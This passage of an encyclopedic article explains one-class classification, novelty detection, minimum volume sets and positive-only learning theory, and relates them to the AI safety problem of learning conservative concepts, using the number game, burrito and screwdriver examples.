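# One-class classification and novelty detection as models of conservative concepts

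## Conservative concepts and learning from one class

In statistics and machine learning, one-class classification means learning to recognise a category from examples of that category alone. For example, an engineer with a year of readings from a healthy turbine and none from a broken one can still fit a rule that flags readings unlike the healthy ones. Novelty detection is much the same task, with more emphasis on what the rule rejects. A conservative concept, a newer idea from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), is a category that a machine learns from examples and draws narrowly, so that it excludes unusual instances even where a simpler rule would include them. The two problems look alike, which raises the question of how much of the newer one the older methods already solve.

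### A boundary that is simple and narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had posed the problem by March 2016 in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. He asked for a simple boundary around a concept's positive instances that classifies as few instances as possible as positive. He illustrates this with a guessing game in which one player has a category of numbers in mind and the other asks whether each of seven numbers belongs to it. The answer is yes for 3, 5, 13 and 19 and no for 4, 14 and 28, and at least four rules fit these answers.

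| Rule | How many whole numbers it admits | What it admits beyond the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | every other odd number, −1 and $9^{999}$ among them |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | 7 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | nothing |

Every rule in the table gives the right answer for all seven numbers, so a learner cannot use those answers to choose between them. A learner that prefers simple rules, as most do, settles on "all odd numbers" and accepts −1 and $9^{999}$, which have little in common with 3 and 19 except being odd. The bare list, by contrast, is as narrow as a rule can be, but it is no simpler than the data and never accepts anything new.

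Yudkowsky wanted something like the two rules in the middle. His definition does not choose between them. The primes leave out 9 and 15 at the cost of a slightly more complicated rule, and nothing in the definition puts a price on complexity. A later essay, *Open-Category Classification*, proposes to set one by having the learner minimise a sum, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{total loss} = \text{training error} + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity} + \text{volume penalty},$$

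where the volume is the share of all possible inputs that the rule accepts and $\lambda$ is a weight. This settles the trade by decree. A heavy volume penalty leads to the bare list and a light one to all odd numbers. Nor is the volume easy to compute, since the possible images are far too many to check one by one, and the accepted share is so small that it would vanish in the sum without some rescaling.

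Readers of the Arbital entry suggested, as a shortcut, penalising an ordinary classifier a hundred times as heavily for false positives as for false negatives. Yudkowsky objected to describing his idea as "a classifier that avoids false positives", arguing that every classifier is supposed to avoid them and the hard part is to say how. For example, the rule "all odd numbers" produces no false positives on 4, 14 or 28, so its penalty on those numbers is zero however heavily false positives are weighted.

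### Burritos and poisons

Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that uses a learned concept as a goal and searches for things that satisfy it. Conservatism would matter much less if the AI only used the concept to sort numbers. In his burrito problem, the user shows the AI five burritos and five other objects and asks it to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat.

Suppose the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups and then builds whatever counts as most burrito-like under that rule. Nothing in the ten examples excludes a burrito containing botulinum toxin, which is mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen like any other burrito. If the user adds a botulinum burrito as a negative example, the simplest rule gains one clause to exclude it, but a burrito containing ricin still passes. If the user adds a ricin burrito as well, one laced with radioactive iodine-131 may still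 pass. A learner might generalise from two poisons to all of them, but it can fit the examples without doing so. The user therefore has to think of every poison in advance, along with every other way a burrito can go wrong.

Positive examples convey this information more efficiently. Five ordinary burritos contain no botulinum, no ricin, and none of the poisons that nobody thought to list. A narrow rule around them excludes all of these poisons, provided that the learner's description of a burrito covers its chemistry (which is why Yudkowsky insisted on a boundary around the causes of the AI's sensory data and not around images). The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that is not a molecular copy of one of the five. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford in May 2016, Yudkowsky said that the rule should cover "as little area as possible" while leaving enough space around the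 examples for a new burrito. He did not think that this would make a powerful AI safe by itself. A strong enough search might find a dangerous instance even inside a simple and narrow concept.

Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, preferred instead to take a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the object most likely to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky replied that if the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative ones are stale, a system that increases this probability may make a burrito far fresher than any in the examples. He granted that a broad enough mixture of hypotheses, including "a burrito can be too fresh", might be conservative in practice.

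In a second comment, Christiano (2016) separated two situations. In the first, the AI has to extend the concept from samples to new cases, which he felt "hopeless" about. In the second, some process exists that could judge any given object, and the AI only has to avoid mistakes about its verdicts. He argued that in the second situation, a learner that can form the concept "definitely a burrito" will earn its reward by keeping to it, so designers don't need to build in conservatism. Yudkowsky asked what would stop the AI from using poisons that the judge's builders did not know about. Christiano thought that a judge modestly stronger than the producer might be enough, because a judge that checks one burrito in a hundred can use fifty times the producer's resources on each check. One-class methods belong to the first situation because they learn from samples without a judge.

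### Ten thousand screwdrivers

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, lists conservative concepts among eight open problems. In its example, a system receives detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. The researchers want a fairly average one, but a tiny screwdriver would be cheaper and easier to produce, and the simplest description of "screwdriver" may well include it. This concern follows a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the agenda, that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values. In the screwdriver example, size could easily be one of those other variables.

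The smallest possible concept, which contains only the 10,000 scanned objects, is no better. The system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it would report that it cannot make a screwdriver.

An ordinary classifier trained on the 20,000 scans is reliable when the negative examples in training resemble those it classifies in use. Searching for the object to which it gives the highest confidence breaks this condition, because the search leads to objects that nobody thought to include among the non-screwdrivers. Image classifiers had already shown the effect. Taylor's talk of the same year, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, recounts an experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy in which a network labelled a picture as a panda with 57% confidence and, after a tiny change to the image, as a gibbon with 99%. One can label such adversarial examples correctly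 and train on them, but people find weird objects hard to judge, and the neural networks of 2016 still had other adversarial examples after retraining.

Taylor and colleagues found similar problems with two other methods. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from demonstrations, would by default also learn a simple way to separate examples from non-examples, and the object that scored highest would be an edge case. Generative adversarial training uses one system to make objects and a second to distinguish them from the real examples. The second system may be too good at this, because detecting a difference is easier than making an object without one. For example, if the first system lacks the exact shades of paint in the training set, its objects could never pass as real.

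They expected good anomaly detection to help several of these frameworks, and proposed that researchers combine it with dimensionality reduction, look for where the result fails, and modify it. They also suggested defining the conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. In the number game, if all four rules in the table remain candidates, only 3, 5, 13 and 19 satisfy all four, so the concept shrinks to that list. If the rule that simply lists those numbers is excluded as too complicated, the concept becomes the primes between 3 and 19, since both of the wider rules contain them. The result therefore depends on which rules the learner considered at the start. A strict relative of this idea in learning theory is the one-sided error model. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) describes this model as one in which the learner sees only positive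 examples and may make no false-positive errors. To be sure of making none, the learner has to stay inside every rule that might still be the true one, so its result also depends on the rules it started with.

Taylor and colleagues ended by saying they were not sure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept. They were also not sure whether concepts that are neither as small nor as simple as possible form a natural kind, a class whose members actually belong together rather than just seeming to. If they do not, there may be no single definition to find, and methods may be conservative in incompatible ways.

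### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The burrito and screwdriver examples both include negative instances, though these contribute little. Taylor had already dropped them in a 2015 post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, which proposed measuring how unnatural a system's products are compared with the examples. Statisticians had worked without them for much longer. Moya and colleagues introduced the term "one-class classification" in 1993, and "novelty detection" followed within a year. Tax's 2001 doctoral thesis at Delft, *One-class classification*, is subtitled "Concept-learning in the absence of counter-examples".

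The positive examples are the training instances that the learner knows to belong to the concept, which this literature also calls the target class. Everything else is an outlier by definition, as Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, put it, and the learner has seen none of it. Nearly all the methods share one scheme, which *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble of one-data support vector* (2026) states in two parts, a score for each instance and a threshold on the score. That paper scores normality and accepts high values. One can as well turn the sign round and use a novelty score $s(x)$, which says how unlike the positive examples an instance $x$ is. With a threshold $t$, the accepted region is

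$$A = \{x : s(x) \le t\}.$$

A crude score for the four numbers is the distance from their mean, which is 10. The examples 3, 5, 13 and 19 then score 7, 5, 3 and 9. With $t = 9$, the detector accepts everything from 1 to 19. It excludes 28, −1 and $9^{999}$, the last two of which "all odd numbers" would accept, but it also accepts 4 and 14, because distance from the mean doesn't depend on whether a number is odd. With $t = 7$, the range shrinks to 3 through 17 and excludes 19, a true member. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the score, since the threshold only sets how far out along that score the boundary lies.

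A detector makes a false rejection when it refuses an instance that belongs to the concept, and a false acceptance when it admits one that does not. Taylor explains in a talk for MIRI that false acceptance is worse for a conservative system, which may refuse some good sandwiches but should not pass a toxic one. With only positive examples, however, only false rejection can be measured, for instance by holding back a tenth of the examples, training on the rest, and counting how many of the held-back ones the detector refuses. *Combining One-Class Classifiers via Meta-Learning* (2011) points out that accuracy, precision and the other usual measures of a classifier's performance all need negative instances.

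That paper uses a way round the gap which starts from an identity. Write $f(x) = 1$ when the detector accepts and $Y = 1$ when the instance truly belongs. Then

$$\Pr[f(x) \ne Y] = \Pr[f(x)=1] - \Pr[Y=1] + 2\Pr[f(x)=0 \mid Y=1]\Pr[Y=1].$$

Suppose that 90% of the instances a detector receives are genuine, and that it rejects 5% of the genuine ones and accepts 88% of all instances. The total error is $0.88 - 0.90 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.07$, of which 0.045 is false rejection and 0.025 false acceptance. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires knowing the share of genuine instances. It also requires the overall acceptance rate, and the paper overstates how widely cross-validation can provide this when it says it can do so for any one-class problem. The rate covers the whole mixed stream, so estimating it requires unlabelled instances from that stream, not just positive examples.

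### Distribution, density, volume and sampling

A distribution divides a total probability of one among the regions of possible instances. Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. If a quarter of all draws falls between 3 and 5 and another quarter between 13 and 19, the average density is three times as high in the first interval because it is a third as long. Volume means length on a line, area in a plane, and the corresponding quantity in more dimensions. For whole numbers, one can count the numbers in a region instead of measuring its volume.

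An accepted region is tight when it contains little volume beyond what it needs to cover the positive examples. Volume matters because it substitutes for the missing negative examples. The distribution of negative examples is usually unknown, but if they were spread uniformly over a bounded space, the false acceptance rate would equal the fraction of that space inside the accepted region.

Independent sampling is the assumption that the training instances and the later test instances all come from one fixed distribution, and that no draw influences another. Under this assumption, if a detector refuses 5% of the held-back genuine examples, we can infer that it will refuse about 5% of future ones. Taylor and colleagues thought the assumption far too strong for a system deployed in the world. Spammers rewrite their messages once a filter is in place, and an army that learns of a tank detector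 will start to disguise its tanks. Taylor's post *conservative classifiers* gives the more extreme case of a program that learns moral judgement from ordinary problems and then has to decide whether to tile the universe with tiny smiley faces. A bound on its average error over ordinary problems does not limit its error on that one. An AI that makes burritos raises a similar problem, because it picks the test instance itself and may pick it for an extreme score. Independent sampling can therefore be plainly false of the burritos the AI makes, even if it fairly describes new burritos from the kitchen that supplied the training examples.

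These definitions lead to three questions about any one-class method. Is its accepted region bounded around the examples, or does it extend without limit, as "all odd numbers" does? What, if anything, does a theorem or calibration procedure guarantee about its errors? What does that guarantee assume about the number of dimensions and the sampling? The following cases again use 3, 5, 13 and 19 as training data, but omit 4, 14 and 28, which a one-class learner never sees.

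## The smallest box around the examples

Suppose each instance is a list of $d$ measurements, such as the cholesterol and insulin levels of a healthy patient, an example from Murphy's *Bayesian concept learning* (2006). One simple learner records the lowest and highest value of each measurement among the positive examples, and accepts a new instance only if all its measurements fall within those ranges. The accepted region is the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains all the positive examples. This box is a rectangle when there are two measurements, and in general it has $2d$ faces.

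If the true concept is also a box of this type, the learner never makes a false acceptance. The true box contains every positive example, so it extends at least as far in each direction as the most extreme example, and the learned box lies inside it. This argument doesn't depend on how the examples or test instances were chosen. It therefore holds even for an instance that a program found by searching for extremes, a case not covered by guarantees that assume independent sampling.

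### How many examples the box needs

The remaining error is false rejection. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable rate of false rejection. Each of the true box's $2d$ faces has a strip along its inside, just thick enough to hold a share $\varepsilon/(2d)$ of the distribution of positive instances. If at least one example lands in every strip, the learned box reaches into all of them, so everything it misses lies within the strips. Together the strips hold at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, so the learner rejects at most that share of positive instances.

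A single draw misses a given strip with probability $1-\varepsilon/2d$, so the chance that $n$ independent draws leave at least one strip empty is at most

$$2d\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2d}\right)^n \le 2d\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon}{2d}\right).$$

To keep this below a chosen probability $q$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2d}{q}.$$

With two measurements and $\varepsilon = q = 0.05$, this gives $80 \ln 80$, or about 351 examples. With a hundred measurements, it gives $4000 \ln 4000$, or about 33,200. This growth is fairly mild, since fifty times as many measurements require about 95 times as many examples.

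*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a more general bound, which is much looser here. It covers any learner that chooses, from a class of rules, one that fits all the labelled examples it has seen. The bound depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Boxes have VC dimension $2d$, so for two measurements at the same tolerances the general bound is about 5,100 examples. Both figures are upper limits, so a learner may need fewer.

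These numbers rely on independent sampling, although the absence of false acceptances does not. *On Learning Sets and Functions* (Natarajan, 1989) describes someone who learns what a sports car is by standing on a street corner in Pittsburgh while a companion points out examples. After a few days this person can classify most cars in Pittsburgh, but may do badly in Beverly Hills. If sports cars form a box, the smallest-box learner would still accept no ordinary car in Beverly Hills, and its only errors would be rejecting sports cars of types that are rare in Pittsburgh.

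### When the concept is not a box

The smallest box around 3, 5, 13 and 19 is the interval from 3 to 19, which accepts 17 whole numbers, including 4 and 11. If the concept is an interval, both belong to it. But in Yudkowsky's guessing game the answer for 4 was no, so accepting it is an error, and 11 may or may not belong. Four examples are also weak evidence of where the ends lie. If the examples are independent draws from one continuous distribution, a fifth has a 1/5 chance of being the lowest and a 1/5 chance of being the highest, so it falls outside the range of the first four with probability 2/5.

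The bound on false rejection still holds when the concept is not a box, because one can draw the strips inside any box that encloses the concept. The protection against false acceptance is lost, however. A disc fills 79% of the smallest square around it, but a ball in ten dimensions fills only 0.25% of its box, so nearly all of the accepted region would lie outside the concept. The corners of a box also accept the highest cholesterol of one healthy patient combined with the highest insulin of another, even if no healthy patient could have both. One mislabelled example can also stretch the box a long way, which is a reason to use regions that need to hold only part of the data.

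Extra measurements sometimes help. All four examples are odd, so if the learner also records whether each number is odd, the smallest box shrinks to the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19. But somebody has to think of recording this. Some guarantees hold without assuming the right class of shapes, but those that come from calibrating a threshold limit only false rejection.

### Classes that have a smallest member

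The proof that the smallest box makes no false acceptances relies only on the fact that two overlapping boxes intersect in another box. The intersection of all the boxes that contain the examples is therefore also a box, and it is the smallest one that contains them. Any class of concepts closed under intersection likewise has a smallest member consistent with the examples, and a learner that returns it accepts nothing outside the true concept.

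Half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, lack this property. On the number line, "at least 3" and "at most 19" are both half-spaces that contain our four examples, but their intersection is the interval from 3 to 19, which is not a half-space. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that in more dimensions, the intersection of all half-spaces containing the examples is their convex hull. In a plane, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

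A learner could return the convex hull of the examples. This would avoid false acceptances, but the learner might never stop making false rejections. Suppose the true concept is a half-plane and all the positive instances lie on a circle inside it. The hull of any sample is a polygon whose corners are the examples. It contains no other point of the circle, so the learner rejects every new instance, however many it has seen.

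*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) shows that positive examples alone are enough to learn a class if and only if the VC dimension of all finite intersections of its concepts grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of dimensions. Half-planes fail this criterion because their intersections include all convex polygons, which can pick out any subset of a finite set of points on a circle and so have infinite VC dimension. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) shows that the criterion stays the same even when positive instances are guaranteed to make up some minimum share of the distribution. Ben-David and colleagues add that a smoothness condition on the distribution does make every class of finite VC dimension learnable.

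In 1987 Natarajan had already worked out what is learnable under the one-sided error model, which forbids false acceptances, when the learner must also return a member of the class. Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, proves the result in full and describes the required approximation as "conservative", 27 years before the Arbital article. The concepts there are sets of binary strings of length up to $n$. The learner has to keep its error below $1/h$ with probability at least $1-1/h$, and the number of examples may grow only polynomially in $n$ and $h$. This is possible if and only if the class meets two conditions:

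- The logarithm of the number of distinct concepts on strings of length up to $n$ grows only polynomially in $n$.
- For each $n$, the class is closed under intersection once the empty set is added to it.

When both hold, the learner returns the smallest concept that contains its examples. If there are $N$ concepts, $h(\ln N + \ln h)$ examples are enough. The same counting argument works for any finite class. For example, there are 5,050 intervals of whole numbers from 1 to 100. With $h = 20$, the formula gives 231 examples, compared with 148 from the strip argument in one dimension.

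The class has to be closed under intersection. Suppose two concepts have a nonempty overlap that is not in the class, and the examples are drawn uniformly from that overlap. Either concept could be the true one, so the learner's hypothesis has to stay inside both. If the permitted error is smaller than the probability of a single string, the hypothesis also has to cover the whole overlap. The only hypothesis that meets both requirements is the overlap itself, which isn't in the class.

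Natarajan also proves that in a class of this kind, a few well-chosen examples determine each non-empty concept. For the interval from 3 to 19, these are 3 and 19, so the 5 and the 13 don't change the answer.

Natarajan conjectured that closure under intersection would still be necessary if the learner could make a few false acceptances. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* refutes this with a class that contains {1}, {2}, and every set {1, 2, $i$} for $i$ of 3 or more. A learner that has seen many 1s and many 2s but nothing else cannot return {1, 2}, because that set is not in the class, but it can pick $i$ at random from $N$ candidates and return {1, 2, $i$}. Any particular wrong number is then included with probability at most $1/N$, so the expected error is small. This satisfies the ordinary standard of learning theory, but it is a poor model of conservatism, because the learner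 accepts a number that none of its examples support.

Random choice matters a great deal in this looser setting. Ben-David and colleagues describe a class that a randomised learner can learn, but the standard axioms of mathematics do not determine whether a learner without randomness can learn it too. Their example needs an enormous infinite domain. For countable domains, such as the whole numbers, they give a definite criterion.

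### The size principle

Returning the smallest consistent concept is safe when the class is right, but it ignores how plausible the slightly larger concepts are. Joshua Tenenbaum's 1999 doctoral thesis, which Murphy summarises, uses Bayes' rule to weigh all the consistent concepts. Suppose someone draws $n$ examples independently and uniformly from a concept $h$ with $|h|$ members. Each example has probability $1/|h|$, so a hypothesis $h$ that contains all of them has likelihood $|h|^{-n}$. This is the size principle. For the number game limited to whole numbers from 1 to 100, the size principle gives these values.

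| Hypothesis | Size | Likelihood of 3, 5, 13, 19 |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 0.00000016 |
| All numbers from 3 to 19 | 17 | 0.000012 |
| Odd numbers between 3 and 19 | 9 | 0.00015 |
| Primes between 3 and 19 | 7 | 0.00042 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 0.0039 |

The likelihood of the primes is about 2,600 times that of "all odd numbers", since four random odd numbers below 100 are unlikely to all be primes below 20. But the likelihood of the bare list is about nine times higher than that of the primes. Tenenbaum's own example has the same problem. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, the hypothesis "powers of two except 32" has a higher likelihood than "powers of two". Only the prior, which is how plausible each hypothesis was before the examples arrived, can count against such contrived rules.

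Taking logarithms shows how this relates to the problem of pricing complexity against volume:

$$-\ln p(h \mid \text{examples}) = -\ln p(h) + n \ln |h| + \text{constant}.$$

If the prior favours simple rules, the first term penalises complexity and the second penalises volume. *Open-Category Classification* lets the designer choose the balance between the two. Here the weight on volume is the number of examples. The designer still has to choose a prior, but it matters less as examples accumulate. For instance, if 20 draws produced only 3, 5, 13 and 19, the bare list would be about 73,000 times as likely as the primes. This is reasonable, because 7, 11 or 17 should have turned up by then if the rule were the primes.

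For boxes, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is the smallest box. Tenenbaum's method doesn't simply choose it, but averages over all consistent boxes. On the number line, with a prior that has no preferred position or scale, the probability that a new point belongs to the concept is

$$\left(1 + \frac{D}{r}\right)^{-(n-1)},$$

where $r$ is the range of the examples and $D$ is the new point's distance beyond that range (zero for a point within it). The formula comes from adding up the weights of all intervals that contain the examples, which gives $1/\big(n(n-1)r^{n-1}\big)$. Requiring the intervals to contain the new point as well replaces $r$ with $r+D$, and dividing the second total by the first gives the result.

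Our examples have $n = 4$ and $r = 16$, so a detector that accepts anything with a probability above one half would accept values up to about 4.2 beyond either end. It would barely accept −1, which has a probability of 51%. With 40 examples over the same range, the margin shrinks to about 0.3. The averaged concept therefore starts wide and tightens around the examples as they accumulate. Murphy calls the smallest-box approach "very conservative" because the box starts narrow and can only grow. Averaging doesn't exclude the corners of the box, since every point inside it has probability 1.

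### Where the examples come from

The tightening depends on the assumption that the examples were drawn from the concept, which Murphy calls strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks instances without regard to the concept and then labels them. If all the positive instances are powers of two, that reflects only how the person picked them, and every consistent hypothesis has the same likelihood. Positive examples still eliminate hypotheses that are too small to contain them, but they never count against one that is too large.

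Murphy works this through for the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 with three equally plausible hypotheses: powers of two, even numbers, and all numbers below 100. The number 88 fits two of the three, so its probability of belonging to the concept is 2/3, while 87 fits only one and has a probability of 1/3. More powers of two would leave both probabilities unchanged. Intervals behave similarly. If the prior on an interval's width falls off exponentially with a scale of 16, weak sampling gives 27 a 61% probability of belonging after four examples ranging from 3 to 19, and still 61% after 400. Under strong sampling with the scale-free prior, the probability is 30% after four examples and about one in seven million after 40.

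People often generalise as if they assumed strong sampling. In Tenenbaum's experiments, adults who saw one green pepper with an unfamiliar name sometimes extended the name to other peppers. After seeing three green peppers called "pogs", they took the word to mean green peppers only. When the three peppers were different colours, they applied the word to all peppers, but not to other vegetables.

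The burritos in Yudkowsky's problem come from the concept, which seems to favour strong sampling. But the size principle also requires every acceptable burrito to be equally likely, and kitchens make some kinds more often than others. If a kitchen makes bean burritos once a month, a week of examples without beans would wrongly count as evidence that burritos never contain them. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor considers searching for a simple set of good burritos, assuming the training burritos are drawn uniformly from it, but calls this assumption too strong.

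Taylor also objects that the method favours burritos with low entropy. In that post a burrito is a file that specifies the position of every atom, so the size of a set is the number of atomic arrangements in it. Ordinary warm burritos have vastly more possible arrangements than small, cold, crystalline ones, which nobody has ever made. Suppose, using unrealistically small figures, that there are $10^{30}$ ordinary arrangements and $10^{20}$ crystalline ones. Accepting the crystalline burritos as well makes the set larger by one part in ten billion, which lowers its likelihood after a thousand examples by only one part in ten million. If the larger set is even slightly simpler to describe, the prior will outweigh this difference and the learner will accept the crystalline burritos.

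Taylor suggested a variation that draws the examples from the universal prior, restricted to the set of good burritos. The universal prior gives more probability to arrangements that a short computer program can produce, so a concept would be penalized more for including crystalline burritos. Taylor thought this fixed the entropy problem but still relied on too strong a sampling assumption, and did not expect it to give reasonable results.

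## Minimum volume sets and density level sets

The smallest box has to hold every positive example, and it stays a box even when the data have some other shape. Statisticians have studied a more general target that has neither restriction. Choose a share $\alpha$ of the positive instances, say 90%, and look for the region of least volume that holds at least that share. If $P(G)$ is the probability that a positive instance falls in a region $G$, and $\mu(G)$ is the region's volume, the target is

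$$G^*_\alpha = \arg\min\{\mu(G) : P(G) \ge \alpha\}.$$

This region, the minimum volume set, is the formal target closest to "cover the examples and as little else as possible". A detector that accepts exactly this region falsely rejects at most 10% of positive instances. If negative instances were spread uniformly over a bounded space, no other region within this limit would have a lower false acceptance rate. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) describes the set as the acceptance region of the most powerful hypothesis test of the positive distribution against the uniform one. The definition has no term for simplicity, so any preference for simple regions has to come from somewhere else.

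A density level set starts from the density $p(x)$ and contains every point where the density is at least some value $\lambda$:

$$L_\lambda = \{x : p(x) \ge \lambda\}.$$

The set of points where the density is at least $\lambda$ has volume at most $1/\lambda$, because its probability is at least $\lambda$ times its volume and cannot exceed one.

### When the two sets coincide

Every density level set $L_\lambda$ with $\lambda > 0$ is also a minimum volume set. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of $L_\lambda$, and let $G$ be any other region with probability at least $\alpha$. The part of $L_\lambda$ outside $G$ has density at least $\lambda$, so its volume is at most its probability divided by $\lambda$. The part of $G$ outside $L_\lambda$ has density below $\lambda$, so its volume is at least its probability divided by $\lambda$. Since $G$ has at least as much probability as $L_\lambda$,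 the second part has at least as much probability as the first, and so at least as much volume. The volume of $G$ is therefore at least that of $L_\lambda$.

A minimum volume set may not be a density level set if the density is flat in places. If positive instances are uniform between 0 and 1, the density is 1 throughout, so a level set contains either the whole interval or nothing. But any part of the interval with total length 0.9 is a minimum volume set for 90%. In general, apart from differences of zero volume, a minimum volume set contains all points with density above some level $\lambda_\alpha$ and none with density below it. If the points at exactly that level have zero volume, the two definitions give the same region, again apart from differences of zero volume.

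They still differ in what the user has to specify. Scott and Nowak prefer to fix the share, since nobody knows the density in advance and its values depend on units. If an engineer records burrito lengths in millimetres instead of centimetres, every density falls to a tenth of its former value, and a fixed $\lambda$ picks out a different region. The 90% region stays the same. (Changes of features that do more than rescale volume can move both.)

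### From balls around the examples to excess mass

Early work estimated the support, roughly the region that holds all of the probability. In 1964 Jean Geffroy estimated the edge of such a region from the outermost sample points in each of many narrow strips. In a 1980 paper on detecting abnormal behaviour, Devroye and Wise drew a ball of radius $r$ around every example and accepted the union of the balls. *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets* (Rigollet and Vert, 2009) calls that paper pioneering. With $r = 1$, the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19 give the intervals from 2 to 6, 12 to 14 and 18 to 20, with a total length of 8, and admit 11 whole numbers. As the number of examples $n$ grows in $d$ dimensions, the union approaches the support if $r$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that $nr^d$ grows without limit. In 20 dimensions with $r = 0.1$, that product reaches one only when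 $n$ is $10^{20}$.

Hartigan turned in 1987 from the support to high-density regions, and looked for a convex region in the plane with the greatest excess mass,

$$H(G) = P(G) - \lambda\,\mu(G).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of volume. Each point contributes $p(x) - \lambda$, so the best region overall contains every point where this is positive, which is again the level set. In practice, one replaces $P(G)$ with the fraction of examples in $G$ and searches a limited class of shapes. In the 1990s, Polonik extended the theory to general classes of sets and studied minimum volume sets directly. In 1997, Tsybakov worked out how fast the error falls for convex and star-shaped regions.

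### Why the shapes must be limited

The four numbers show what happens as the class of shapes grows.

| Shapes allowed | Smallest region that covers all four examples | Total length | Whole numbers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interval | 3 to 19 | 16 | 17 |
| Two intervals | 3 to 5 and 13 to 19 | 8 | 10 |
| Three intervals | 3 to 5, 13, and 19 | 2 | 5 |
| Four or more | 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 0 | 4 |

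With no limit on the number of intervals, the smallest region that contains the whole sample is the list of examples itself, which has zero length. If the examples came from a continuous distribution, this list has zero probability under it, so the detector will reject every future instance. More data does not help, because a list of a million points also has zero length. Restricting the allowed shapes rules out this solution, which is the role Yudkowsky gave to the word "simple".

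The shortest single interval that holds at least three of the four examples runs from 3 to 13 and has length 10. The other candidate, 5 to 19, has length 14. Rejecting 19 therefore makes the interval more than a third shorter than one that holds all four examples.

Fixing a penalty $\lambda$ does not always lead to the same region as fixing a share. Each example is worth 0.25, so the interval from 3 to 13 has an excess mass of $0.75 - 10\lambda$, compared with $0.5 - 2\lambda$ for 3 to 5 and $1 - 16\lambda$ for 3 to 19. The interval from 3 to 5 beats it at any penalty above 1/28, and the interval from 3 to 19 beats it at any penalty below 1/24, so no penalty makes 3 to 13 the best choice. Scott and Nowak met the same limitation with decision trees. They used a penalty because it made the search much faster, but they could reach many of the solutions, not all.

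### An estimator with guarantees for finite samples

Theoretical results before Scott and Nowak described only the limit of ever larger samples. Their estimator comes with bounds for a given number of examples $n$. It works as follows:

1. Choose a class of candidate regions, a share $\alpha$, and an acceptable probability of failure $q$.
2. Find a tolerance $\varphi$ such that, with probability at least $1-q$, the fraction of examples in each candidate is within $\varphi$ of its true probability, for all candidates at once.
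3. Keep the candidates that contain at least a fraction $\alpha - \varphi$ of the examples.
4. Return the one with the smallest volume.

When the tolerance holds, the smallest candidate with a true probability of at least $\alpha$ passes step 3, so the region returned has no more volume than that candidate. It can have more volume than the true minimum volume set only because the class lacks a good enough shape. The region also contains at least $\alpha - \varphi$ of the examples, so its missing mass, the shortfall of its true probability from $\alpha$, is at most $2\varphi$.

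For a finite class of $N$ regions, a suitable tolerance is

$$\varphi = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/q)}{2n}}.$$

For the 5,050 intervals of whole numbers from 1 to 100, with four examples and $q = 0.05$, the tolerance is 1.24, so even an interval containing none of the examples passes step 3 and the guarantee is empty. By the formula, reducing the missing mass to 5% takes about 9,800 examples. Natarajan's figure of 231 depends on the assumption that the true concept is one of the intervals. Without that assumption, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error rather than its inverse.

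Infinite classes need a tolerance based on the VC dimension $V$, and Scott and Nowak use

$$\varphi = \sqrt{\frac{32\,(V \ln n + \ln(8/q))}{n}}.$$

For rectangles, where $V = 4$, a missing mass of 5% then requires about 3.3 million examples, compared with 351 under the smallest-box argument. Much of this gap comes from the loose constant 32, so the larger figure overstates how many examples a learner needs.

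The bound on missing mass applies to future draws from the distribution that supplied the examples. The bound on volume also requires independent examples, but it makes no assumption about test instances because volume depends only on the region. It therefore still applies when a program chooses the test instance. It limits the volume of the region available to such a program, but not how bad the worst instance in that region is.

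The estimator tends to choose regions that are too small, because step 3 relaxes the requirement on probability. Scott and Nowak therefore add a parameter $\nu$ between $-1$ and 1, and keep candidates that contain at least $\alpha - \nu\varphi$ of the examples. Setting $\nu = 1$ gives the original rule, and $\nu = 0$ gives Polonik's. At $\nu = -1$, the region's true probability mass is at least $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-q$, though its volume is larger. A designer who wants to avoid false acceptances would keep $\nu$ near 1.

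### Letting the data set the price of complexity

A single class of regions may be too crude or too rich. Scott and Nowak's second estimator searches many classes together, and gives each region $G$ a tolerance $\varphi(G)$ that grows with the complexity of its class. It chooses the region that minimises

$$\mu(G) + 2\varphi(G)$$

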